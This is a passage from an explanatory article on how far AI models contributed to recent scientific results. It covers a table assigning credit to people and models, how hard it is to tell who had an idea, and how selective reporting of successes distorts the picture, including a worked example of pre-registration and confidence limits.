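| Enzyme system | People chose the enzyme family, and Claude chose the system | Public DNA databases | Laboratory tests of the RNA only |
| Gluon formula | People found the exception, and GPT-5.2 Pro found the formula | Calculations by hand | Proof and comparison with standard methods |
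| CodeScientist | The model, with selection and advice from people | Experiments run by the model's code | Reviewers, code inspection and replication |
| Shadow evaluations | People set the questions, and agents chose the approach | Experiments run by the agents | The original authors |

In all six projects, people did more than set a goal and leave the model to confirm that it had succeeded. The models' contribution was closest to pure labour in the protein project, where an established kind of optimisation might have worked as well. In the gluon project, the models did little of the early calculation but generalised from particular cases to a rule. The enzyme search is the hardest to classify, because a broad prompt can still point to a place where experts expect to find something.

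Strong evidence that a result is correct does not show who had the idea. The gluon formula has a proof, and the gene-transfer hypothesis had laboratory evidence before the model proposed it, but both results depended on earlier work by people. A correct answer can come from retrieval, reasoning or both, as with the forgotten proofs that GPT-5 found for Erdős problems.

### The projects nobody announces

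Companies and research groups choose which projects to publicise, so the reported cases are a poor guide to how often these methods work. If 100 groups try a method and five succeed, five announcements may look like a trend even though 95% of attempts failed. The CodeScientist paper is more informative than most announcements because Jansen and colleagues reported how many ideas they tested and how many claims the reviewers rejected. Nobody outside Google knows how often scientists asked the co-scientist a question and got no useful answer.

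Selective reporting also makes it hard to learn which parts of a setup matter. Suppose 100 projects use a hint from an expert and 10% of them succeed, while another 100 use no hint and 1% succeed. If only the successes are published, readers see 11 projects, ten of which used a hint. They would see the same proportion if hints made no difference but ten out of every 11 projects used one. To tell the two cases apart, readers need to know how many projects failed with and without a hint.

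Even publicized successes may look better than they are, because announcements often come before outsiders have had time to look for earlier work or repeat the experiment. Mestre's objection appeared within days because other experts who knew his unpublished research told him about the announcement. In a less active field, a similar overlap might go unnoticed for years.

Researchers could reduce this bias by publishing their questions, prompts and budgets before they start, then reporting every outcome. Smith did something similar for the ablation of the scientific-method scaffold. Shadow evaluations suit this approach because the questions are fixed and someone already knows an answer. With no successes in two attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 78% (the 95% upper limit). If 20 attempts all failed, the limit would fall to 14%.
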